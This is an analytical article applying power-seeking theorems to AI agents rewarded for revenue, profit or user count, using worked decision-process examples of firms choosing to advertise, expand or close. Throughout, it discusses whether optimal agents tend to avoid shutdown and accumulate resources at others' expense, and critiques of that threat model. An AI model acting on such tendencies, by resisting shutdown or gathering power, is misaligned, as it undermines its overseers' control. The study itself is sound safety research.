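# Power-Seeking Theorems and Revenue, Profit and User-Count Objectives

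## Reward functions, resources and three business measures

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results that give conditions under which an agent pursuing a goal does best by keeping its options open or gathering resources. A resource is anything that makes further actions available to the agent that has it, such as cash, computing power, staff, data or legal permission. AI safety researchers developed the theorems to make precise an older worry that a capable AI system with a harmless-looking goal might end up competing with people for resources. The usual examples of such goals are whimsical, like making paperclips, but a company that hands decisions to an AI agent is more likely to reward it for revenue, profit or users. Do the theorems imply that an agent rewarded for one of these will gather resources?

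Most of the mathematics comes from three papers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves results about what is optimal for most goals in a given environment. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that draws resources from different regions of its world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. All three formalize an earlier informal argument.

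### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to preserve themselves, protect their goals and amass resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that several instrumental values would help agents with very different final goals to succeed, in many kinds of situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

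According to Bostrom, an agent may not find it worthwhile to spend its resources on getting more if it has no easy way to acquire them or turn them into something useful, or if its competitors have similar powers. He also gives heavy discounting of the future as a reason not to invest in technology. A firm in a competitive market can meet all of these conditions at once.

### A subscription business as a decision process

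Turner and colleagues state their results for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent acting over time. The model has a set of world states and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters must be included in the state. A reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for every step of delay, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient and an agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to later rewards.

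A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its value is the expected total

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds, and every reward function in a finite process of this kind has at least one.

Suppose a small business charges each subscriber $10 a month and spends $6 a month serving each one. Every month, the business is in one of four states.

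| State | Users | Revenue | Spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| Campaign | 100 | $1,000 | $1,800 | −$800 |
| Large | 200 | $2,000 | $1,200 | $800 |
| Closed | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the business is Small, the agent running it can hold, advertise or close. Advertising leads to a Campaign month that costs $1,200, after which the business becomes Large and can stay Large. Closing is permanent. The campaign always works in this example to keep the arithmetic short, but a more realistic transition function would give it some chance of failing.

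If the reward is monthly profit, staying at Small forever is worth 400/(1 − γ), while advertising next month and then staying at Large is worth −800 + 800γ/(1 − γ). Advertising is worth more when γ exceeds 0.75. That threshold is very low for a monthly discount factor, since at 0.75 a dollar received in a year is worth about three cents today. The threshold rises with the cost of the campaign. If advertising costs A dollars, the threshold is A/(A + 400), so at $39,600 only an agent with γ above 0.99 would advertise.

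### Three claims that are easy to run together

Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would be useful to them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit, and argues that the step from the first to the second needs its own defence. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too.

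An optimal agent may not acquire a resource that would serve its goal, even if it has a single goal and no scruples. In the subscription business at γ = 0.5, being Large is worth $1,600 in discounted profit and being Small is worth $800, so a bigger subscriber base would help. The optimal policy is still to hold, because the campaign's $800 loss cancels the whole discounted gain and leaves a value of zero. The claim that an optimal agent would acquire a resource is stronger than the claim that the resource would serve its goal, because it also depends on the cost of acquisition and the agent's alternatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about the instrumental value of actions in general, which it says depends on their costs and alternatives.

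An optimality theorem alone does not establish the further claim that a system trained with this reward will acquire the resource, because training may not produce an optimal policy, or even a system that pursues the reward. Turner and colleagues say that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite decision processes, though they expect the key conclusions to hold more broadly. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the results do not establish power-seeking by learned policies. The theorems' implications for revenue, profit and user-count objectives therefore mostly concern optimal agents, and experiments are needed to find out what trained agents do.

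### Revenue, profit and user count

Accountants and economists distinguish stocks from flows. In the United Nations' *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 System of National Accounts, stocks measure economic value at a point in time and flows measure changes in it over a period. A stock is the accumulated result of earlier flows. Cash in the bank, servers and data are all stocks. The distinction also applies to things that do not appear on a balance sheet, such as subscribers.

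Revenue is a flow, which the international accounting standard, as summarized in IAS Plus' *IFRS 15*, defines as "income arising in the course of an entity's ordinary activities". The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (2014) bases the amount on what the business expects to be entitled to in exchange for the goods or services it transfers, and treats the costs of winning and fulfilling a contract separately. Spending is not subtracted from revenue, so a business that sells a product for $10 when it costs $12 to supply still adds $10 to revenue with each sale.

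Revenue also differs from cash received. A subscriber who pays $120 for a year in advance adds $120 to cash at once and $10 to revenue each month, as the business provides the service. A loan or a share issue brings in cash but no revenue. An agent rewarded for revenue has a reason to seek such cash only if it makes later sales possible.

Profit is also a flow, equal to revenue for the period minus the spending charged to that period. National accountants would class a figure of this sort as a balancing item, because they derive it by subtraction and cannot measure it independently of the entries behind it. Profit can also diverge from cash, because accountants often spread the cost of a long-lived asset over the years of its use, but in the subscription business every bill falls in the month it arises. Profit can be negative, as in the Campaign month. If serving a subscriber cost $12, every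 open state would lose money and an agent rewarded for profit would do best to close.

User count is a stock. Next month's number is this month's number, plus the people who join, minus the people who leave. Price and spending affect it only by changing who joins and who stays. If the business could double its subscribers to 200 by charging nothing, its revenue would fall to zero and, at $6 a month to serve each subscriber, it would lose $1,200 a month.

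User count is an unusual measure because most businesses treat users as a resource and want them for later sales. A company that rewards an agent for user count turns something it values as a means into the agent's final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies this kind of confusion between instrumental and terminal goals. The agent gathers users because it is rewarded for them. Whether it also gathers cash or computing power as a means to that reward is the same question that arises for revenue and profit.

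### From a measure to a reward

To turn a measure into a reward function, the company must also decide when to give reward, and this choice can change which policy is optimal. Here x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the monthly values of the measure.

The simplest scheme gives a reward of xₜ every month, which produces the discounted total used above. In Turner and colleagues' model, reward depends only on the state, so the state must include everything the measure depends on. For user count, that is the number of users, and for revenue, it is the number of users and the price. For profit, the state must also include the month's spending, which is why Campaign is a separate state in the example and not just an action.

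A company can instead reward the cumulative total. If it rewards the running total every month without end, the best policy is the same as under the ordinary discounted total. Each xₜ counts in its own month and every later one, which only multiplies the discounted total by the constant 1/(1 − γ). If the company rewards the total once, at a deadline, early and late months count equally, and the best policy depends on the length of the period. Over three months the campaign earns less total profit than holding, over four they tie, and over five or more the campaign earns more. The state now needs a running counter. For user count, the cumulative total is a strange quantity, user-months, in which one person who stays a year counts the same as twelve who each stay a month.

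Lastly, the company can reward the agent only for the final level, such as the number of users on 31 December or the profit of the last month. Earlier levels don't count. This is natural for a stock, such as the number of users, but it has an odd effect with profit, because the $1,200 advertising bill falls in an earlier month and so doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

The table sets holding against an immediate campaign under each scheme.

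| Measure | Paid every month, without end | Paid on the three-month total | Paid on the third month's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Campaign is better for any γ above 0 | Hold $3,000, campaign $5,000 | Hold $1,000, campaign $2,000 |
| Profit | Campaign is better if γ is above 0.75 | Hold $1,200, campaign $800 | Hold $400, campaign $800 |
| User count | Campaign is better for any γ above 0 | Hold 300, campaign 500 user-months | Hold 100, campaign 200 |

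The agent has a reason not to advertise only if its objective is profit and the reward includes the month of the bill. Under revenue or user count, the campaign would remain optimal even if it cost a million dollars, as long as the agent could pay. If the business needed the money in the bank first, cash would be a resource in the strict sense, and even an agent indifferent to spending itself would have to be careful with it.

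The contrast is weaker for very patient agents. Some theorems concern average reward per step over an unlimited future, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. On this measure, the campaign yields $800 a month and holding yields $400. The advertising bill doesn't affect the average because it occurs only once.

### What each family of theorems takes as input

Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward. They take a reward function, reassign its values among the states in every possible way (the resulting set is its orbit), and compare how many of these functions favour each action. The four profit figures in the example can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. One assignment is the actual profit function; in some others, Closed pays $800 a month and the best policy is to shut down immediately. A result that holds for most of the 24 therefore may not hold for the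 actual profit function. The theorems also concern options, such as avoiding shutdown, rather than assets. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with a fixed utility function that scores the final state of a world divided into regions. Resources determine which actions the agent can take in each region. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, a highly capable agent nearly always tries to extract resources from regions whose condition does not affect its goal, provided that those resources are more useful than the ones needed to extract them. A company can use its own objective as the utility function. A reward based on a measure's final level fits the model without changes, and cumulative profit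 fits if the final state includes the running total.

Tarsney's model gives an agent a random utility function over the outcomes at the end of a finite decision tree. The probabilities must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utilities, and the agent must almost surely not be indifferent among all outcomes. These conditions represent ignorance of what the agent wants. The philosopher Gallow similarly starts with an imagined superintelligent agent whose intrinsic desires are wholly unknown. Someone who has told an agent to maximize profit is not ignorant in this way, and a result that holds with high probability for a random goal may still fail for profit maximization.

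## What "most reward functions" says about one named objective

Turner and colleagues prove that certain actions are optimal for most reward functions, and they define "most" by counting the ways of reassigning rewards among states. A company that tells its agent to maximize revenue, profit or users has chosen one of the functions counted. A firm small enough to check by hand is the easiest place to see how much the count implies about that one function.

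The agent running this firm begins at Start, where it can either wind the firm down, which leads to a permanent Wound Down state, or keep trading, which makes the firm Small. The agent can keep a Small firm Small for as long as it likes or expand it once, to Regional or National, both of which are permanent. Each move takes a year and always succeeds.

### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do from a state by listing its visit distributions. A visit distribution records how often the agent will be in each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted:

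f(γ) = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …

Here e(s) is a list with a 1 in the position for state s and a 0 everywhere else. If the agent winds the firm down, it makes one visit to Start and then γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits to Wound Down, or 9 when γ is 0.9. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits to each state times that state's reward.

The visit distributions depend only on the environment and the discount rate, and the goal determines only the rewards. An agent at Start can choose among four visit distributions: close, stay Small, go Regional or go National. An agent at Small has three, and an agent at Wound Down has one. In this sense, an agent has more options at Small than at Wound Down, whatever its goal is.

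### POWER

To measure how useful a state is across many goals, Turner and colleagues average over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of the optimal policy for R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

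The average requires a probability distribution over reward functions. In the paper's main example, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, because the agent can only collect that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. If it can visit the other state but has to return on the next step, POWER is lower and falls towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

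In the firm example, Small has POWER 3/4, the expected highest of three draws. Wound Down, Regional and National are dead ends, so each has POWER 1/2. By this measure, a national business that can never change has no more POWER than a closed one. Turnover, headcount and cash add to POWER only if they let the agent reach further states.

POWER also depends heavily on the distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution puts all its probability on a reward function that rewards only the shutdown state, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Similarly, whenever the goal is known, the average is over a single reward function, and POWER is just the best future reward the agent can get under it, expressed per step. For an agent that certainly maximizes profit, seeking POWER means moving to the state with the highest attainable future profit per step, so it would close if every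 way of trading lost money.

### Why swapping rewards produces a majority

Suppose the four lasting states (Wound Down, Small, Regional and National) have four different rewards. As in the subscription business, there are 24 ways to assign them. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future settles in the state with the highest reward, because the years before it gets there don't affect the average. Winding down is best in the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 assignments that give Wound Down the highest reward, and trading is best in the other 18. A full orbit would also move the reward at Start, which gives 120 functions instead of 24, but the shares stay the same because the agent spends only one step there.

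Turner and colleagues reach this kind of result without listing the cases. If a reward function makes winding down strictly best, swapping the rewards of Wound Down and Small produces a partner function in which Small has the highest reward, so trading is strictly best. Swapping again restores the original function, so different functions have different partners. Therefore, at least as many reward functions make trading strictly best as make winding down strictly best.

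The pairing doesn't work in reverse. If National has the highest reward, it still does after Wound Down and Small are swapped, and trading is still best. Reward functions like this one account for the surplus.

The formal definition of "most" is weaker than the everyday word. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy the opposite inequality. Ties don't count for either side, and an even split is enough. The three-to-one majority in the firm comes from three separate swaps, which exchange Wound Down with Small, Regional or National. Each swap turns the same 6 functions into a different set of 6. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million such symmetries must have a more pronounced incentive than an environment with one.

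### From the swap to the theorems

Proposition 6.9 extends the argument to every discount rate. It compares two actions available in the same state, such as trading and winding down. It applies when the visit distributions that follow trading contain a copy of those that follow winding down, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. If the agent can't return to its starting state after winding down, trading leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. If the agent also can't reach the later states another way, trading is optimal at least as often as winding down for most such distributions.

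The firm meets these conditions. Swapping Wound Down and Small turns the path "close and stay closed" into "trade and stay Small", which is one of the three paths open to a trading firm. The size of the majority depends on how much the agent values later rewards. With γ near 0, the agent compares only next year's rewards for Small and Wound Down, so the 24 functions split 12 to 12. With γ near 1, they split 18 to 6 in favor of trading.

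A small change to the firm can break the symmetry. If the agent had to spend a year getting a licence before the firm could become Small, no trading path would match the closing path year for year, and Proposition 6.9 would not apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that its symmetry requirements are hard to satisfy.

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by covering only agents that maximize average reward. It replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. The year spent on the licence therefore has no effect, like the one-off advertising bill in the subscription business. If one set of these long-run distributions contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining alternatives, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set.

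Corollary 6.14 concerns a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. In the paper's example from the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on a "game over" screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

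Each of the firm's four lasting states has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 reward functions. The corollary's count is therefore 18 to 6 against Wound Down, but it is also 18 to 6 against National, so the result gives the agent no general reason to grow.

### Revenue, profit and a failing firm

The table replaces the arbitrary rewards with yearly figures of the kind that a company might use.

| Measure | Wound Down | Small | Regional | National | Best lasting state |
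|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, in millions of dollars | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | National |
| Profit, in hundreds of thousands of dollars | 0 | 2 | 4 | −3 | Regional |
| Profit of a failing firm, same units | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 | Wound Down |

The revenue row and the profit row above the failing firm describe the same business, which sells $20 million a year as a national chain but loses $300,000. A patient agent takes the business national if rewarded for revenue, but stops at Regional if rewarded for profit. The agent in charge of the failing firm closes it.

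Each row contains four different values, so its orbit splits 18 to 6 in favour of trading, whether the firm should expand as far as possible or shut. The failing firm's profit function is one of the 6 in its orbit that make winding down best, and the revenue function is one of the 18 in its orbit that make trading best. Finding out which group a function belongs to requires looking at its values, which already determine the optimal policy.

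The argument against winding down is much shorter for revenue and user count, and needs no permutations. Neither can be negative in this model, and both are zero for a closed firm, so closing can't beat trading. This argument doesn't apply to profit, which can be negative.

Turner and colleagues nevertheless write that their results apply "not just to distributions over reward functions, but to individual reward functions". This is technically true, because the theorems cover distributions that put all their probability on one function. But the theorems show only that, across that function's whole orbit, at least as many permutations favour trading as favour winding down. This is true for the failing firm, even though its optimal policy is still to close.

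The other functions in an orbit can also be strange objectives. In the 6 permutations of the revenue row that favour winding down, a closed firm takes in $20 million a year. No revenue measure would produce those figures, so counting only plausible objectives could exclude these permutations.

### From staying open to acquiring resources

Turner and colleagues describe their conjecture about resource accumulation as an extrapolation from these results, which are about keeping options open. They also say they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. The model has one agent and no separate quantity for resources, so cash or computing power can appear only as part of the state, where it affects which states the agent can reach next.

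A proof might begin with two firms, one with $5 million and one with $1 million. The richer firm can do anything the poorer one can, if it can leave the other $4 million in the bank. If the cash balance is part of the state, each path open to the poorer firm has a counterpart for the richer one, so the richer firm should have at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

This would show that having the money is useful, but getting it takes time. The paper includes an example in which seeking POWER is a detour. One move leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach three lasting outcomes, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. With random rewards and a very patient agent, the move to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3.

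In a business version, a firm can either raise money and wait or open a shop immediately. If it waits, it can hold the money permanently, open the shop later, or open the shop and then turn it into a chain. If it opens the shop now, it can keep the shop or build the chain, but it can no longer hold the money. Waiting leaves more options open, but it is the best first move only if holding the money is the best of the three lasting outcomes, which is true for a third of random reward functions. For the other two thirds, waiting delays the best outcome by a year.

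Thorstad objects that the leap to resources is part of a larger gap. The argument that AI agents threaten humanity requires what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems instead support a claim about avoiding shutdown. That claim helps explain why people would find it hard to stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to try. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting.

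Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. One is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, both to use them and to stop people from using them against it. Thorstad replies with Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. The same applies to a firm that ruins its suppliers and rivals, because it then has fewer companies to buy from, license to or merge with.

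The other way is to say that an agent that seeks POWER is already seeking power in the worrying sense, even though POWER is only the ability to achieve goals and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

The conclusion matters for a commercial agent even if humanity is in no danger, because a company would want to know if its agent was going to borrow heavily or buy up competitors. But staying open still doesn't imply acquiring things. Of the 18 functions that make trading optimal, 6 make it optimal to stay Small forever.

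### Permutations and the actual agent

Thorstad also objects that permutations are "motivationally inert", using an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. If the agent values shutdown at 3, the best state in the left room at 2 and the best state in the right room at 1, it will shut down. It would go right if the values of shutdown and the best state on the right were swapped, and a different swap would send it left. But these hypothetical swaps don't affect what the agent does, because it acts on the values it has.

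*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the claim about "most" reward functions. On the internal reading, the claim describes how a given agent will behave. But an agent that is uncertain about its reward already accounts for that uncertainty when it maximizes expected value, so it has no further reason to care about permutations of its reward function. On the external reading, the claim is that the agent could easily have turned out differently. A slightly different design or training process might have produced one of the permuted functions, so an agent that accepts shutdown has its goal by luck.

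Thorstad doubts that an agent could easily have had permuted goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the available actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit one.

The external reading fits business objectives poorly for another reason. Companies make mistakes when they specify rewards, but the likely mistakes don't usually permute the intended rewards. A company that meant to reward profit but left out the costs would get the revenue row of the table, and its agent would take the firm national instead of stopping at Regional. The revenue row is not in the orbit of the profit row, because it contains different numbers. The theorems also apply to the orbit of the mistaken function,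 but they don't show where in that orbit the function falls. Listing the likely errors and working out the best policy for each would be a more useful way to estimate the risk from badly specified rewards.

Tarsney uses permutations more defensibly, to represent an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants. On this view, 18 out of 24 permutations means a 3/4 probability that the agent will keep the firm open. Tarsney connects this to the difficulty of alignment, because it may be hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed a tendency that agents with unknown goals have by default.

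This defence answers the objection that the probability has no effect on the agent, since the probability is meant to describe what an observer should expect. The defence is less useful to a company that has named its objective. The company may not know which goal its trained system has, and in that case the 3/4 might serve as a starting point. But the same 3/4 would apply to an agent trained to write polite emails, and by relying on it the company would ignore whatever it had learned from watching its own agent.

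Not knowing an agent's desires also supports only some conclusions about its behaviour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping its options open. A firm could have all three tendencies without ever buying anything. Thorstad draws on Gallow's result to argue that concluding an agent will pursue power requires stronger assumptions.

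Turner and colleagues concede part of the point. In a footnote to their definition of "most", they note that it gives every permutation equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. In their discussion, they write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where the theorems' conditions hold. They add that there is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

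Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs its own argument. When the objective is revenue, profit or user count, we know nearly everything about the measure in advance. The remaining uncertainty is about the environment, namely how much a loan, a data centre or an acquisition would add to the measure and what it would cost. Counting reward functions doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because the theorems take the environment as given.

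### Four ways to be closed

Thorstad also objects that the theorems' implications depend on how the modeller counts states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

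If defenders of the theorems accept this result, then according to Thorstad the danger isn't durable, because designers can remove it by giving their agents a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but argues that it undermines the original result. If the agent's choice depends on how it values the states, then shutdown being only one state among many is little evidence that the agent will avoid it.

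Suppose the agent must send the closed company's records to one of four warehouses, and each warehouse counts as a separate end state. The firm then has seven lasting states, four closed and three trading. If each is equally likely to have the highest reward, winding down is best in 4 cases out of 7, up from 1 in 4, even though the firm's customers, costs and prospects have not changed. Theorem 6.13 now applies in the opposite direction, because the closed states contain a copy of the trading ones.

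Turner responds to this type of objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. One critic had imagined a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, every sequence of actions leads to a different state and all states have equal POWER. Another suggestion was that a single end state could really be a million states that look alike to people. Turner answers that the modeller doesn't get to choose the states, because the way an agent encodes its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of its task, determines what they are. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is five googolplex different states is a factual claim about the agent's encoding, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

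Turner is right that the count is a matter of fact once the agent exists, but in a business somebody has to decide what the agent observes. An agent that sees only a dashboard of yearly figures has one closed state. An agent that reads all the company's files can tell the four warehouses apart, but it can also distinguish many more kinds of trading firm. The majority might well favor trading again, depending on details that have nothing to do with money. Two companies with the same market and objective could get opposite majorities because they gave their agents different files.

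Their agents would still behave the same way. A closed firm has no revenue, profit or users, wherever its records are. With four closed states, the revenue row has 210 distinct permutations, and 120 of them assign the $20 million to a closed firm. But an agent rewarded for actual revenue still expands to National.

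## Objectives built from a few measured quantities

A company's objective is something its accountants or engineers already measure, or a formula that combines a few such measures. The measure or formula determines the reward in every state, so the company doesn't choose a number for each state separately. This rules out permutations of the rewards that would assign a closed firm $20 million in annual revenue.

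The set of objectives that a company might choose is not closed under permutation, because shuffling the values of a realistic objective usually produces one that nobody would write down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), a sequel to the 2021 theorems, addresses this by counting only objectives that belong to a set chosen in advance. It also drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally.

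### Counting only the allowed objectives

The theorem concerns any procedure that takes an input, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. Θ is the set of allowed inputs. The orbit of an input inside Θ is the set of its permutations that are also in Θ. A and B are sets of outcomes. For the firm that can wind down, stay Small or expand, A could contain only Wound Down, and B could contain the three trading states.

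The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every orbit inside Θ has n permutations that pass a test on every input in the orbit that makes the agent more likely to choose A than B.

- Each of the n permutations turns it into an input that makes B more likely than A.
- Each of the new inputs is in Θ.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new input, even if they start from different inputs that favour A.

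Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit inside Θ, at least n times as many inputs favour B as favour A. In the proof, each of the n permutations turns the inputs that favour A into an equally large group of allowed inputs that favour B. These n groups don't overlap, so together they are n times as large as the group that favours A.

If Θ contains every reward function, the firm passes the test with the same three swaps, and the theorem again gives an 18 to 6 majority for trading. The theorem also answers a question Turner and colleagues left open, since a million suitable swaps would guarantee a majority of at least a million to one.

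The ban on overlaps is necessary. Turner and Tadepalli construct an orbit of six inputs, with two swaps that each turn every input favouring A into one favouring B. The orbit splits three to three, because both swaps send the three inputs favouring A to the same three inputs favouring B. Without overlaps, two such swaps would guarantee B at least a two-to-one majority.

The test also applies to agents that don't maximize anything. Suppose the agent running the firm picks at random from the lasting states that bring in at least $5 million a year. Two states qualify under every permutation of the revenue figures. In 12 of the 24 permutations, both are trading states, so the agent trades. In the other 12, one is Wound Down, so the agent is equally likely to trade or close. No permutation makes closing more likely than trading. Even an agent that minimized its reward would trade under 18 of the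 24 permutations, although it would close the firm under the actual revenue figures. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any procedure that chooses between outcomes based only on their expected utilities, if B contains enough permuted copies of A.

### When only one objective is allowed

Now suppose the company will reward only revenue, so that Θ contains a single function. Theorem 3.6 requires that a permutation turn any allowed function that favours closing into an allowed function that favours trading. If revenue favours closing, this condition fails, because Θ contains no other function. If revenue favours trading, the condition holds automatically, because there is no function that favours closing to retarget. Checking the condition therefore means checking whether revenue favours closing, so the theorem adds nothing.

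Adding objectives to the list doesn't necessarily help. The firm's revenue and profit figures aren't permutations of each other, so if the company might choose either, each is the only member of its orbit in Θ and has to pass the test separately.

Thorstad objects that power-seeking theorems assume little about what designers will choose, when the question is what will happen given the choices people are likely to make. Restricting Θ partly meets this objection, because Θ can then exclude objectives that designers wouldn't choose. But the theorem doesn't determine which objectives belong in Θ. Knowing a great deal about the designers also makes Θ small, which leaves fewer objectives to count.

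### Permuting weights instead of rewards

Many practical rewards are weighted sums of features, which are measured quantities such as revenue or the number of users:

R(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Here x₁(s), x₂(s), … are the values of the features in state s, and w₁, w₂, … are the weights the designer gives them. A permutation now moves weights between features, so it can move the weight from revenue to users, but it can't assign $20 million of revenue to a closed firm.

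This change can strengthen the tendency. For example, suppose an agent on a small grid must first step left or right. On the left it can settle on a blank square or a triangle, and on the right on a blank square, a circle or a star. If every square can have its own reward, the right side can fit only one copy of the left side's options, so the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permutations favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape, blank squares are worth zero and there are three weights to permute. As long as one weight is positive and no two are equal, the agent heads for the shape with the largest weight, which is on the right in two thirds of the permutations. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square, which is available on either side.

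Features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features of the firm are whether it is open and whether it is closed, there are only two weights to swap, and the three-to-one majority for trading becomes an even split.

In other cases, the symmetry disappears. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, x and y. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The outcomes on the right are those on the left with their signs reversed, but swapping the weights on x and y doesn't reverse signs. If both weights are −1, the agent can earn at most 2 on the left and −1 on the right. Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so every permutation of this reward favours going left.

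Turner and Tadepalli apply feature-based rewards to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward is a weighted count of the items the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. When the weights are positive, swapping the key's weight with any of the other three turns a weighting that favours staying into one that favours leaving, so at least three times as many weightings favour leaving as staying.

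A business could have the same structure. Suppose a firm can serve only one city, either its home city or, if it takes out a loan, one of three others. It would find the same number of customers in each. The firm rewards the agent for customers but gives each city a different positive weight. If the loan itself doesn't affect the reward, borrowing is optimal in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the weights. These assignments are plausible objectives, because a firm might care most about any of the four cities.

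An objective that only counts customers gives all four cities the same weight. Permuting equal weights changes nothing, so the objective's orbit contains only the objective itself. The agent can do as well at home as anywhere else and has no reason to borrow. If it could serve all four cities at once, it would borrow, because the other three would add customers. That conclusion depends on each city having a positive weight and doesn't involve permutations.

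### Positive and negative weights

Suppose developers train an agent to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* against a fixed opponent, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has when the game ends. The signs of the weights can greatly change what the agent learns. If every weight is zero, training has nothing to reinforce, and the agent will probably lose quickly to any reasonable opponent. If every weight is negative, the agent should learn to throw its resources away and collect no more, after which losing the game doesn't lower its reward. If a resource has a positive weight, the agent should learn to gather as much of it as possible, which requires surviving. These are predictions based on the form of the reward, not experimental results.

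Permutations add very little here. If a positive weight moves from one resource to another, the objective still rewards gathering a resource, so there are no objectives without that incentive for a permutation to convert.

The prediction for negative weights depends on the starting position. A player who began with an enormous stockpile might have to build factories to use it up, or defeat an opponent who could interfere. Similarly, an agent told only to cut a firm's costs might first have to raise money to buy the firm out of a long lease.

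The prediction for positive weights also requires that the agent can gather the resource without ending up with much more of something that has a negative weight. In a business, revenue and cost usually rise together, so a positive weight on revenue isn't enough to predict what a profit maximizer will do.

### Revenue, cost and users as features

The table lists three features of each of the firm's lasting states. The revenue and cost figures give the same profits as before, and the user numbers are based on an assumed payment of $100 a year per customer.

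| State | Revenue, in millions of dollars | Cost, in millions of dollars | Users, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound Down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Regional | 5 | 4.6 | 50 |
| National | 20 | 20.3 | 200 |

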